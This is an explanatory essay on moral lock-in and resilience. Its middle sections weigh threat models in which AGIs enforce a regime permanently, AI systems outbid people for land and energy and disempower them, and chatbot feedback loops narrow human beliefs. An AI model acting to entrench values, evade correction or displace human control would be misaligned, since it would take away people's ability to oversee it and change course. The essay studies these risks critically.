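MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments about agreement and trade moved him close to 10%, and he later settled on 5–10%. These are rough personal judgments, but they have large consequences. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would then add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%), while making every surviving future as good as possible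 would add 72% (80% × 90%).

This comparison is between solving each problem completely, and nobody knows how to do either. MacAskill thinks that improving the future is probably harder than protecting it, so he puts the two in the same range of importance instead of concluding that improving it matters 36 times as much.

### Popper and Berlin on the perfect society

Two twentieth-century philosophers had already attacked the idea of designing an ideal society. Karl Popper used the term "utopian engineering" for choosing the ideal state first and then working out how to reach it. He argued that rebuilding a whole society changes too many things at once for anyone to learn which change caused which result, so such a plan can't be tested the way a new school or a new tax can.

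In a passage that appears in Project Syndicate's *Utopia*, Popper writes that such a plan "demands a strong centralized rule of a few" and is likely to lead to dictatorship. Rebuilding a society takes a long time and upsets many people, so the planners have to ignore complaints, and will ignore reasonable ones too. In *Utopia and Violence* (1948), Popper adds that no scientific method can settle which ideal is right. When people with rival ideals can't persuade each other, they have to give up or use force.

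Popper's objection is strong against a plan that makes people miserable for the sake of a later paradise. It is weaker against a world that everyone already enjoys, because he relied on complaints to reveal mistakes. Chickens can't campaign against their treatment, and people might design digital servants never to protest, so even the most open society could miss wrongs done to either.

In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), Isaiah Berlin objected that a perfect society is impossible even in theory, because genuine values conflict. Complete liberty for the strong is incompatible with equality for the weak, and perfect justice may leave no room for mercy. People have to choose, and every choice loses something of value. He also thought belief in a final harmony was dangerous, because hardly any sacrifice would seem too great if it made humanity happy forever.

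Moorhouse and MacAskill can accept that values conflict, since they compare futures with the best one humanity could actually reach, not with perfection. But if no common scale can rank a very free society against a very equal one, there may be no fact about what percentage of the possible value either achieves. They make what they acknowledge is a substantial assumption, that for any two futures, either one is better or both are equally good.

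MacAskill also agrees with much of Popper's warning. He writes that "committing today to some particular vision would be a great mistake", and would rather aim for "viatopia", an intermediate society that can guide itself towards a near-best future. A reader in the discussion thread goes further, arguing that humanity will probably miss the best future whatever it does, so it should concentrate on making society better at improving itself and settle for a very good one.

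### Imperfect worlds make moral mistakes too

Danger and hardship did not stop Roman slavery, and they haven't stopped factory farming. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 they were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year, according to Forethought. If this is a moral catastrophe, it developed in a world with plenty of wars, accidents and failed experiments. Everyday failures reveal weak bridges and unpopular policies, but they don't show people that an accepted practice is wrong.

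Williams's remedies are faster intellectual progress and a society flexible enough to act on what it learns. Both are easier to achieve in a safe and prosperous world. If Americans decided that eating animals was wrong, for instance, they would have to retrain about half a million meat workers and change what farmers grow. A society struggling to survive might not have the resources to do this.

But Williams also rejects the idea that people should avoid wrongdoing by doing as little as possible. A society that did so would fail in its duties to help others, and its children would be as ignorant as their parents. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly warn that people could become so afraid of moral error that they stifle the freedom they need to correct it. A comfortable world has an advantage over a dangerous one only if its people keep looking for their mistakes and can correct them before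 they become permanent.

### Would a life without risk have a purpose?

Another objection to a perfect world is that its inhabitants would have nothing worth doing. This concerns how good their lives would be, not how likely the world is to end in disaster. Like the argument from broken experiments, it counts against a world without everyday harm but not against existential security. Even in common-sense utopia, scientists would have discoveries to make.

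In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which technology can do everything humans can do, and do it better. The loss of paid work is the smaller problem, since people could fill their time with hobbies, exercise and raising children. The larger one is that many of those activities would lose their point too. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill gave the same fitness, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their brain, and a robot might look after children better than their parents could.

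His first answer is that people in a solved world could enjoy themselves far more than anyone does now, and technology could remove the feeling of boredom. Their experiences could also have value beyond pleasure if they spent their time appreciating beauty or understanding deep truths. They could take up activities for their own sake and set themselves goals that require their own effort, like a climber who walks up a mountain instead of taking a helicopter.

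Other purposes would come from relationships and traditions. A machine can't keep someone's promise to do something in person, and a friend may want a song because of who wrote it.

How far these answers succeed depends on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure matters, losing useful work doesn't matter as long as people are happy enough. If achievement matters, it may also matter whether failure would have had serious consequences. Someone could reasonably think that curing a disease is a greater achievement than winning a difficult game, and that only games would be left in a solved world.

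It would be perverse to keep a disease so that doctors had something to cure. If some achievements do need real danger, people could still choose to climb without ropes or cross an ocean alone. They would be risking their own lives without making everyone else accept a greater chance of human extinction.

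## Could a mistake become permanent?

A society that makes a serious moral mistake can still correct it later, as many slave-owning societies did. Rulers have often tried to prevent such changes, and in the long run they have failed. Advanced AI might let them succeed, and it might also make a mistake permanent without anyone intending it.

### Why past regimes did not last

Rulers die, and they can't fully control what their successors believe. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later her half-sister, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. MacAskill uses both queens as examples in his Forethought essay on whether anything done this century could have lasting effects. Values also drift without a change of ruler, because children don't adopt all of their parents' values.

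Hitler crushed his opponents inside the Nazi party, and Pol Pot abolished religion in Cambodia and purged his own followers, but foreign armies destroyed both regimes. Every ruler has also needed soldiers, police and workers, who can refuse orders or revolt. Droughts, epidemics, new inventions and the rulers' own blunders have upset many plans.

Some acts of suppression did have permanent results. It has been much easier to destroy a way of life permanently than to keep one in place. Between 1209 and 1229, a crusade launched by Pope Innocent III killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France. By 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe, and it did not return when the papacy later lost much of its power.

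This record covers only rulers who were mortal and depended on other people, so it is weak evidence that attempts to fix the future would also wear off under rulers who don't die or need anyone else. MacAskill argues that an unpredictable history can still end in a permanent outcome, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

### How AI could remove the causes of change

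The fullest version of this argument is in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman published in October 2022, according to Forethought's *Carl Shulman* page. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a human can. MacAskill retells their argument with the example of a single dominant power that wants to enforce a constitution forever.

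This power would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It would then either let the AGI run the country or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making disloyal machines. It would store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident or attack could destroy them all. Working AGIs might change as they learned, so the power would periodically reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

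Copies protect against gradual decay as well as sudden loss. Suppose that each year any given bit of a stored file has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping by accident. With three copies, a computer can compare them and restore whatever value the majority agree on. This fails only if at least two copies of the same bit flip in the same year, which has a probability of

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

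or about three in a million. With seven copies, at least four would have to flip, and the probability falls to about one in 29 billion. Oral traditions and human institutions have nothing comparable, since each generation passes on its own errors along with the original.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes most of them at once. Copying would also preserve any mistake in the original, including a moral error the founders might have written into the constitution.

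| What ended or changed past regimes | What advanced AI might change |
|---|---|
| Rulers died | Digital minds don't age, and medicine might stop ageing in humans |
| Successors had different values | Rulers could copy themselves or choose the values of the next generation |
| Institutions drifted from their founders' aims | The original AGI could check its successors |
| Soldiers and citizens rebelled | Machines could enforce the law, and designed citizens might never want to rebel |
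| Rivals conquered them | One power could dominate the world, or defence could become much easier than attack |
| Inventions and disasters upset their plans | Better forecasting would prevent many surprises, and inventions would stop once there was nothing major left to invent |

MacAskill illustrates several of these changes with Stalin. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

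MacAskill thinks the subjects of a permanent dictatorship would be more likely to support it than to secretly hate it, contrary to the usual picture. Most new minds would probably be AIs, and whoever designed them could choose what the AIs wanted. A ruler who knew that nobody would ever rebel wouldn't need to watch or punish anyone, so such a world might look free to a visitor.

Even if all of this works, the regime could still end or change in two ways. A strong enough outside power could overthrow it, or its constitution could call for its own revision. In principle, a hegemon could write a procedure for moral inquiry into the constitution instead of a list of conclusions, and the AGI would enforce that just as reliably.

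The argument also assumes that people will learn how to give an AGI a lasting goal and confirm that it has it. If they can't, the enforcers may drift like every institution before them, though a world run by AIs with the wrong goals could also become permanent. The checking step is harder than the comparison with ghosts implies. A constitution has to apply to situations its founders never imagined, and the original AGI might not understand successors that had learned far more.

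Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he names this possibility, known as lock-in, as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had no in-depth technical report to support it, only some informal notes by Riedel, a physicist who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. That work supplies the missing detail, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years in advance.

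### Lock-in with many rulers

None of this requires a world government. MacAskill points out that two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AIs to uphold it. Each would need to verify that the other's AIs really had the goal of upholding the treaty, which would take much better methods for reading an AI's internal workings than people have now. Countries might want such treaties for good reasons, such as avoiding a war.

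Borders could also become permanent without an agreement if defending territory became much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage, but attackers eventually overcame them. MacAskill thinks defenders' advantage might last in conflicts between star systems. If it did, whoever first claimed a star could keep it forever, so the rules for the first claims would determine who held power. "Finders keepers" would favour the strongest groups at the time, and an auction would favour the richest.

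He also thinks this choice could come early, because a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies within reach. But humanity is nowhere near capturing the Sun's whole output, so the choice would come early only if AI first caused an enormous industrial expansion.

Individuals might lock in their own views. If people could edit their beliefs and desires precisely, a religious believer or a party loyalist might choose to make their convictions unshakeable. Some of these choices would last because they removed any desire to undo them. For example, someone might choose to obey a particular teacher and to keep wanting to obey. MacAskill expects social pressure to push ordinary people the same way, for instance by rewarding those who made themselves unable to hold a view their neighbours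 found abhorrent.

Parents could do something similar to their children. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better theories. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that could choose its children's values might end moral progress simply by trying to raise good people.

### How soon could it happen?

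A regime wouldn't need to start out with the means to last forever. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to keep power for 10 years. It uses that time to make itself very likely to last another 20 years, and then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first 10 years, 5% in the next 20, 2.5% in the next 40, and so on. Its chance of never losing power is

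0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 81%.

If the risk instead stayed at 10% for each of these lengthening periods, the government would have only a 35% chance of surviving the first ten, about 10,000 years, and no chance of surviving forever. Steadily falling risk could therefore preserve a bad government indefinitely, just as it could preserve a civilisation that had reached existential security.

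MacAskill expects AI to speed up technological progress so much that these powers arrive within years or decades of each other. He cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, which in August 2025 put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%. If AI then improved itself rapidly, a country with a small lead could soon become far stronger than all the others. New weapons and persuasive ideologies would threaten its position, so its leaders would have strong reasons to secure their power, at least temporarily.

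Some measures that keep leaders in power would also make everyone safer. Widespread surveillance, for example, could stop a terrorist from releasing an engineered virus, but it would also help stop a rebellion. Well-meaning leaders may be as tempted as cruel ones to make their system permanent. If they had just built a decent society, they might think it reckless to leave fascists a chance of taking over later. The wish to remove existential risk could therefore lead to a mistake that nobody can correct.

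Along with the argument, Forethought published MacAskill's overall estimate that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third by 2100. He expects most of the fall to come from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. An expected fall of a third would fit a one-in-three chance that this century settles nearly everything and a two-in-three chance that it settles almost nothing. MacAskill isn't confident that any of the events he describes will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to deserve attention.

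### Losing control without a tyrant

A permanent mistake could happen without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of its civilisation through many ordinary decisions, without a coup, a sudden jump in AI abilities or a plot by AI systems.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Their answer is partly that people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, but more that economies and states need people to function, which is a less visible influence. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies therefore have to attract workers and please customers. Even brutal regimes needed people to grow food and staff the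 army, and those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

AI could remove this need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. An AI that could do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply would leave them little to move into. A company that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose business to one that didn't. People would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make them even easier to replace. States funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what their citizens wanted.

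Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. The relative form would be easy to miss. Suppose human spending grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%, with AI systems and the companies that run them buying the rest. After 30 years, people would be spending about 80% more than before, but their share of all spending would have fallen from 70% to about 7%. By then, most of the economy might be building computers for purposes no human cared about.

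The absolute form could follow if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed they were losing control, they could struggle to stop it, because each part of society would weaken the others' ability to resist. Voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, for example, but companies growing rich from AI could spend profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If the companies won, they would grow richer and have more to spend. Kulveit and colleagues don't think anyone has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this. Making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't be enough, because people as a whole could still lose control even if every owner got exactly what they asked for.

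In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the story contains only feedback that makes things worse. He thinks it treats society as sliding towards disaster without resisting. Historically, people have organised against technologies, split into factions and changed course. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares an invention to an open door that people can decline to walk through.

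People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Fear of AI might likewise cause strikes, bans or violent conflict long before AI could do what people feared. Jedlička calls such a sudden social break a "social singularity". He expects different countries to adopt AI at different speeds and some trends to reverse.

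This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment will happen smoothly or that it is the default, but a weaker reason to think that people could reverse it once it was well advanced. A general strike works because employers need workers, and by the late stages they wouldn't. The dispute is largely about whether a strong enough reaction comes while people can still withhold something that others need. Even a fierce conflict might not prevent a permanent outcome, because the winner might want to make sure that no such conflict happened again.

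The two routes to lock-in also call for opposite remedies. A dictator makes a mistake permanent by eliminating competition, while in gradual disempowerment competition forces everyone to hand over control. An authority strong enough to stop companies and countries from racing to replace people could prevent gradual disempowerment, but it would also be well placed to lock in its own values.

### Can people and chatbots talk each other into an error?

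Beliefs could also become stuck even if people kept their jobs and political power. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a loop between people and large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Developers train these models on what people write and prefer. The models then influence their users, whose new writing and preferences help train the next models. Qiu and colleagues suspect that an error could grow stronger with each pass through this loop.

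Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity. At every step, each person takes a measurement with some random error, tells the AI what they now believe, and hears the AI's summary of what everyone believes. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating a belief as being as reliable as its holder says it is, and a weight of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as reliable as that.

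People treat the AI as an independent source, but its summary already includes what they told it earlier, so they count their own opinions twice. They become more confident, the AI learns from that confidence, and it gives them the same evidence again.

When one unit of confidence passes from the AI to N − 1 people and back, its size becomes

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this number is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially, while the real evidence grows only in proportion to time. Before long, new measurements hardly affect anyone's opinion, and the group keeps whatever view the early ones happened to produce.

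With one AI and 100 people (N = 101), mutual trust only has to exceed 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 numerical simulations at each of three values of this product. At 0.9, the group's belief converged on the truth. At 1.0, it still moved towards the truth, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, the group became certain of a wrong answer in every run.

"Wrong" here means anything other than exactly right. Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the group has zero probability of settling on exactly the right value, but it may still end up close. The early measurements largely determine the size of the permanent error, so a group that starts with good evidence could stay very nearly right forever. The outcome would be much worse if the early evidence was misleading, or if most people shared a prejudice at the start.

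The result also depends on how trust changes with the size of the group. If the weight given to each opinion stayed fixed, almost any level of trust would exceed the threshold with a million users. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the number of opinions grows, and a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. Suppose the AI gave all its users together only as much weight as one independent source. Then (N − 1) × λ₁ would equal 1 for any number of users. Lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than themselves.

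People can also check facts, and AI systems can learn some abilities without copying human opinion. The model leaves out both influences, and Qiu and colleagues don't know how strong they are compared with the loop.

### What happened in the simulation

Qiu and colleagues then tried the loop with beliefs written in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with different opinions on a topic, as well as an authority whom the group considered an expert, though it knew only what they had told it. In each round, the authority summarised the group's opinions, and the simulated people read the summary and revised their views.

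The opinions came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They were about whether public debate had become stupider since Donald Trump was first elected, whether population decline was good for future generations, whether the Citizens United ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her ideals by staying on the Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis. Another model, GPT-4.1, placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

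On all four topics, the range of opinion shrank and the group moved to one end of the scale, about 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg case, opinions started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across eight runs. Some of the simulated people completely reversed their position, while others retreated to vaguer, more hedged versions of their original view.

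The simulation is weak evidence about real people. One model simulated all 100 people, so they shared its biases, and their instructions told them how far to trust the authority. They had no friends, rival experts or new facts to consider. The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement under favourable conditions, but it can't show whether a belief formed that way would survive contrary evidence.

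### What happened in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They first removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use. A language model then listed the concepts in each conversation, and the researchers arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts inside broader groups. Most of their tests covered the 2.5% of concepts most strongly connected to morality, politics or religion.

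Their main measure, "lineage diversity", asks how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. If |T| is the size of the whole tree and |G| is the size of the smallest group that contains both concepts, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of |T|/|G|) / log|T|.

The score is 1 if every pair of concepts is unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of about 5.4 million concepts, a score of 0.5 would mean that a typical pair shared a group containing about one in 2,300 of the concepts.

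Qiu and colleagues checked whether the trend bent on the days the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences, such as the seasons or user growth, change gradually, so a sudden bend would suggest that the new version caused it. They had data for three switches, two for GPT-3.5-turbo and one for GPT-4. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three, and each result was statistically significant. The other measures gave mixed results at the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch, and topic entropy, a measure of how evenly conversations are spread across topics, rose slightly.

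To check that this wasn't just a change in who was using the site, they also followed the most active 1% of users and estimated how each version update affected the same person's messages, allowing for language, the passage of time and how much that person used the site. To put these estimates on a common scale, the table shows each one divided by the standard deviation of the variation the regression left unexplained.

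| Measure of diversity | Change per update, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, all conversations | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| Lineage diversity, without automated use | −0.04 | 0.35 |
| Lineage diversity, moral, political and religious concepts (main measure) | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Depth diversity, same concepts | −0.00 | 0.98 |
| Topic entropy, same concepts | −0.14 | 0.035 |
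| Jaccard distance (how little two conversations overlap), same concepts | −0.14 | 0.03 |

All six estimates are negative, but only two are statistically significant, and the main one narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The largest is only about a seventh of a standard deviation. The six measures also come from overlapping sets of conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

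Over the year as a whole, the moral, political and religious concepts in GPT-4 conversations became less diverse, but those in GPT-3.5-turbo conversations became more diverse on the main measure. Heavy users of the site tended to bring up a narrower range of concepts over time, while light users brought up a wider range. Qiu and colleagues suggest that new users may keep finding new uses for a chatbot, and that light users who find it unhelpful may leave.

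They consider the evidence preliminary and aren't certain why the drops occurred. For example, a new version might be better at some task and attract many similar requests, which would reduce the variety of the messages without changing anyone's opinion.

### From sameness to lock-in

Other research doesn't settle whether AI is narrowing human thought. Qiu and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people's opinions became less varied, or their biases stronger, after they used AI. But some of the experiments used artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories, that have little in common with everyday conversation. The closest earlier technology is the algorithms that recommend videos and posts. Some experiments found that these algorithms trap people among views like their own, others found the opposite, and reviews of the field haven't reached a firm conclusion.

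Recommendation systems adapt to each person, but developers train chatbots mostly to please users in general, so a chatbot could pull everyone towards the same view. Adapting it to each user would not necessarily help, since the mathematical model gives the same result for a loop between one person and one AI if their mutual trust is high enough.

Even a clear loss of diversity would be far from lock-in. People can talk about fewer subjects without changing their beliefs. If they do come to share a belief, it may be true, as most people now agree that the Earth goes around the Sun, or it may be false and dropped when better evidence arrives. A false belief that resists evidence for a generation may still die out with the people who hold it. WildChat covers one year and records what people talked about, so it bears only on the earliest part of any move toward lock-in.

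Qiu and colleagues propose better tests. Researchers could give volunteers a browser extension that randomly alters a chatbot's answers and see how the volunteers' opinions change over time. They could also give the agents in simulations new facts to see whether a settled group still responds to them.

People can stop using a chatbot, and its developers can retrain it, so nothing in the loop itself makes an error last for thousands of years. Such an error could matter much more if it came just before a decision that was hard to undo. If chatbots had already narrowed people's views when a government wrote a constitution for machines to enforce, the machines might preserve an opinion that people would otherwise have outgrown.

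## Does suppressing small failures make large ones worse?

People in a very safe world might be in danger even if their values were sound, because living without small failures could leave them unable to cope with a large one. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this argument in a 1979 article, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", and developed it in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). He thought trying to eliminate risk was futile and made people less safe.

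In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*, denied that the accident had proved him wrong. He wrote that people learn by trying things and correcting what goes wrong, as when scientists reject failed theories and voters throw out bad governments. He thought opponents of nuclear power wanted to replace trial and error with "trial without error", which would forbid people to try anything new unless it was guaranteed to do no harm.

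Wildavsky thought that no new technology could meet that standard and that the steam engine would certainly have failed it. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and later ones are safer because the early users found the faults. If fewer people try a technology, more of its faults go uncorrected.

Wildavsky called the attempt to prevent predicted harms "anticipation" and the capacity to recover from unexpected ones "resilience". He wanted a balance between them, but worried about the effects of trying to guard against every conceivable danger. Small firms couldn't afford to, so a few large organisations would take over. He conceded that serious accidents would then become less likely. But an unexpected one would more likely be catastrophic, because everyone would respond in the same way, probably too late, and prevention would have used up the resources needed for recovery. He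 preferred several sources of energy, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate.

Wildavsky accepted that anticipation is sometimes better. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review essay that covers *Searching for Safety*, reports that he favoured it when people could predict what would happen and knew what to do about it. If either condition failed, he wanted more resilience, since preventive measures might do more harm than good. *Risk and Safety* (Wildavsky and Wildavsky) says that anticipation requires knowing what the harm would be, how likely it is and which remedy would work. Resilience requires less foresight, but it needs a large stock of wealth, knowledge and organisation that people can apply to any problem.

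The book also proposes a "rule of sacrifice", under which a system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. An economy adapts, for instance, because some firms go bankrupt. Short objects that the rule barely addresses fairness, since errors often hurt people who didn't make them. He also thinks Wildavsky gives too little credit to governments, whose public health monitoring helped reveal many hazards that people had unknowingly lived with.

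### How prevention could backfire

The general mechanism starts when people prevent small, frequent shocks. They then put more at stake, for example by building more houses or borrowing more money, or their defences decay from disuse. Finally, a rarer shock exceeds what the preventive measures can handle and does more harm than it would have before.

Writers in several fields have made versions of the argument that suppressing small failures makes large ones worse. The ecologists C. S. Holling and Gary Meffe argued in 1996 that managers who hold a forest or river steady make it less able to absorb disturbances. The economist Hyman Minsky held that "stability is destabilizing", because investors who see little risk take more of it. Nassim Taleb and the political scientist Mark Blyth made a similar argument about politics in 2011, when several Arab governments that had long seemed stable faced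 revolts.

Even if prevention makes the rare disaster worse, it can still reduce the total harm. Suppose a river floods a town every ten years and does $10 million of damage each time, or $1 million a year on average. A levee that stops nine floods out of ten cuts the average loss to $100,000 a year if nothing else changes. If people build so much behind the levee that the remaining flood does $50 million of damage, the average loss is $500,000 a year, half what it was before. Leaving aside the cost of the levee, the town loses overall only if that flood does more than $100 million of damage. In general, preventing all but one in *k* failures reduces total harm as long as the remaining failures become less than *k* times as harmful.

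### Wildfires

Fire crews can easily put out a mild fire but can do little against an extreme one, so the fires that escape are mostly extreme. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect the "suppression bias". This bias is separate from the better-known problem that putting out fires leaves more fuel for later ones.

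Almost no landscape is free of firefighting, so Kreider and colleagues used a simulation to isolate its effect. They gave each fire a random starting day and random weather, then ran it under five policies. One policy was to do nothing, and three were normal firefighting with crews arriving after four, two or one hours. The fifth, a "progressive" policy, let mild fires burn and concentrated on the more intense ones. They simulated five million fires across a range of dryness and another five million across a range of fuel levels.

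| Result | No firefighting | Maximum firefighting | Progressive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each fire that burned at high severity, compared with no firefighting | – | More than twice as high | About 17% lower |
| Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 | 14 | 44 |
| Years for burned area to double as fuel builds up | 94 | 19 | 133 |

Maximum firefighting raised the average severity of fires as much as 102 years of climate change would. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area under this policy, compared with 4% when nobody fought the fires. The real share in the United States is 98%.

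But firefighting still reduced the total area burned, and the faster growth in the table starts from a lower base. In this simulation, crews could only shrink a fire, so fighting a fire never made it more damaging. Much of the suppression bias comes from which fires remain, just as a hospital that quickly cures all its mild cases is left with sicker patients on average, although nobody has become sicker.

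Unburned fuel can make later fires worse in absolute terms. The simulation showed that fires burn more severely where there is more fuel, but it didn't account for fuel left by past firefighting, so it may understate the total effect. However, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* modeled Mediterranean landscapes and found that strong, active firefighting cut the burned area by up to about 89%, and large fires made up a smaller share of what remained. Whether firefighting leaves mainly huge fires therefore depends partly on how well crews can fight them.

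Kreider and colleagues recommend letting mild fires burn where it is safe. They accept that this may be impossible near homes and that it would probably expose people to light smoke more often.

### Calm markets and banking crises

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested Minsky's idea on banking crises. A typical developed country has one only about once every 37 years, so they needed a long record. They collected stock prices from 60 countries, going back to 1800 for Britain and the United States, and matched them with a list of 259 crises. For each country and year, they measured volatility, or how much monthly stock returns varied, and compared it with the country's earlier trend.

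After allowing for inflation, government debt and other influences, Danielsson and colleagues found that unusually low volatility over the previous five years predicted crises, but the level of volatility didn't. They estimate that a 1% fall in volatility below its trend translates into a 1.01% rise in the probability of a crisis. The effect was smaller when they averaged over one year (0.64%) or ten (0.84%). They suggest that people need a few years of calm to become overconfident, but that after a long time the calm seems normal and stops encouraging extra risk-taking.

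Low volatility also predicted crises fairly well. A prediction based only on low volatility would rate a randomly chosen year in which a crisis began as riskier than a randomly chosen year in which none did about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

More limited data support the step between calm and crisis. Lending was unusually high after periods of low volatility in 37 countries since the 1960s. Leverage, the amount of assets financial institutions hold for each dollar of their own capital, was also unusually high after such periods in 31 countries since the 1980s.

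The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Danielsson and colleagues found no link between volatility and crises from 1800 to 1913, when few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships. Volatility fell between 1949 and 1972, but the sample contains no banking crises from those years, when governments regulated finance tightly and restricted the flow of money across borders. In an earlier version of the paper, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2016) reported that the effect was stronger where markets were more prominent and less regulated. Low volatility seems to be dangerous mainly when banks are free to respond by taking more risk.

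The study also measures calm without identifying its cause. Markets may be calm because a government rescues every bank in trouble, or because few banks are in trouble. The results support Minsky's claim about how people respond to stability, but they don't show that governments would make the system safer by letting more small banks fail.

### Building behind levees

In 1964 engineers built levees around the village of Char Jabbar in Bangladesh, and many people moved in behind them. In November 1970 a cyclone sent water over the levees and killed about 6,000 people. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) gives this as an example of the "safe development paradox", in which protection attracts people and makes them less prepared. The geographer Gilbert White had identified the problem in the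 United States in the 1940s, according to *Sociohydrology*.

Ferdous and colleagues studied Bangladesh's Jamuna River, which has had a levee on only one bank since the 1960s. They compared a protected rural area with an unprotected one, and a town behind a strong levee with a town behind a weaker one. The population grew faster in the better-protected places. In another pair of districts, population density rose by 22 people per square kilometre a year on the protected side and by 10 on the unprotected side.

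When the river reached a record height in 2017, the flood killed 3 people per 100,000 in the protected rural area and 1 per 100,000 in the unprotected one. It killed 2 per 100,000 in the town with the stronger levee and 1 per 100,000 in the other town. Water covered a similar share of the protected and unprotected land, so the extent of the flooding doesn't explain the difference.

However, given the populations of the four areas, these numbers imply only about nine deaths altogether, so one capsized boat could have changed the result. The areas also differed in literacy and access to electricity, and Ferdous and colleagues advise caution. Even if the threefold difference in the countryside is real, people behind the levee would be safer in the long run if it prevented more than two-thirds of equally deadly floods. They also had less damage from ordinary floods and more economic growth.

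The evidence that levees attract building is stronger. In *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, Ding, Lin and colleagues examined thousands of American levee systems and several decades of land-cover maps. After levee construction, urban growth sped up by 62% on the protected floodplains, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. The researchers measured how much people built, not how much damage they risked, and they acknowledge the difference in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*.

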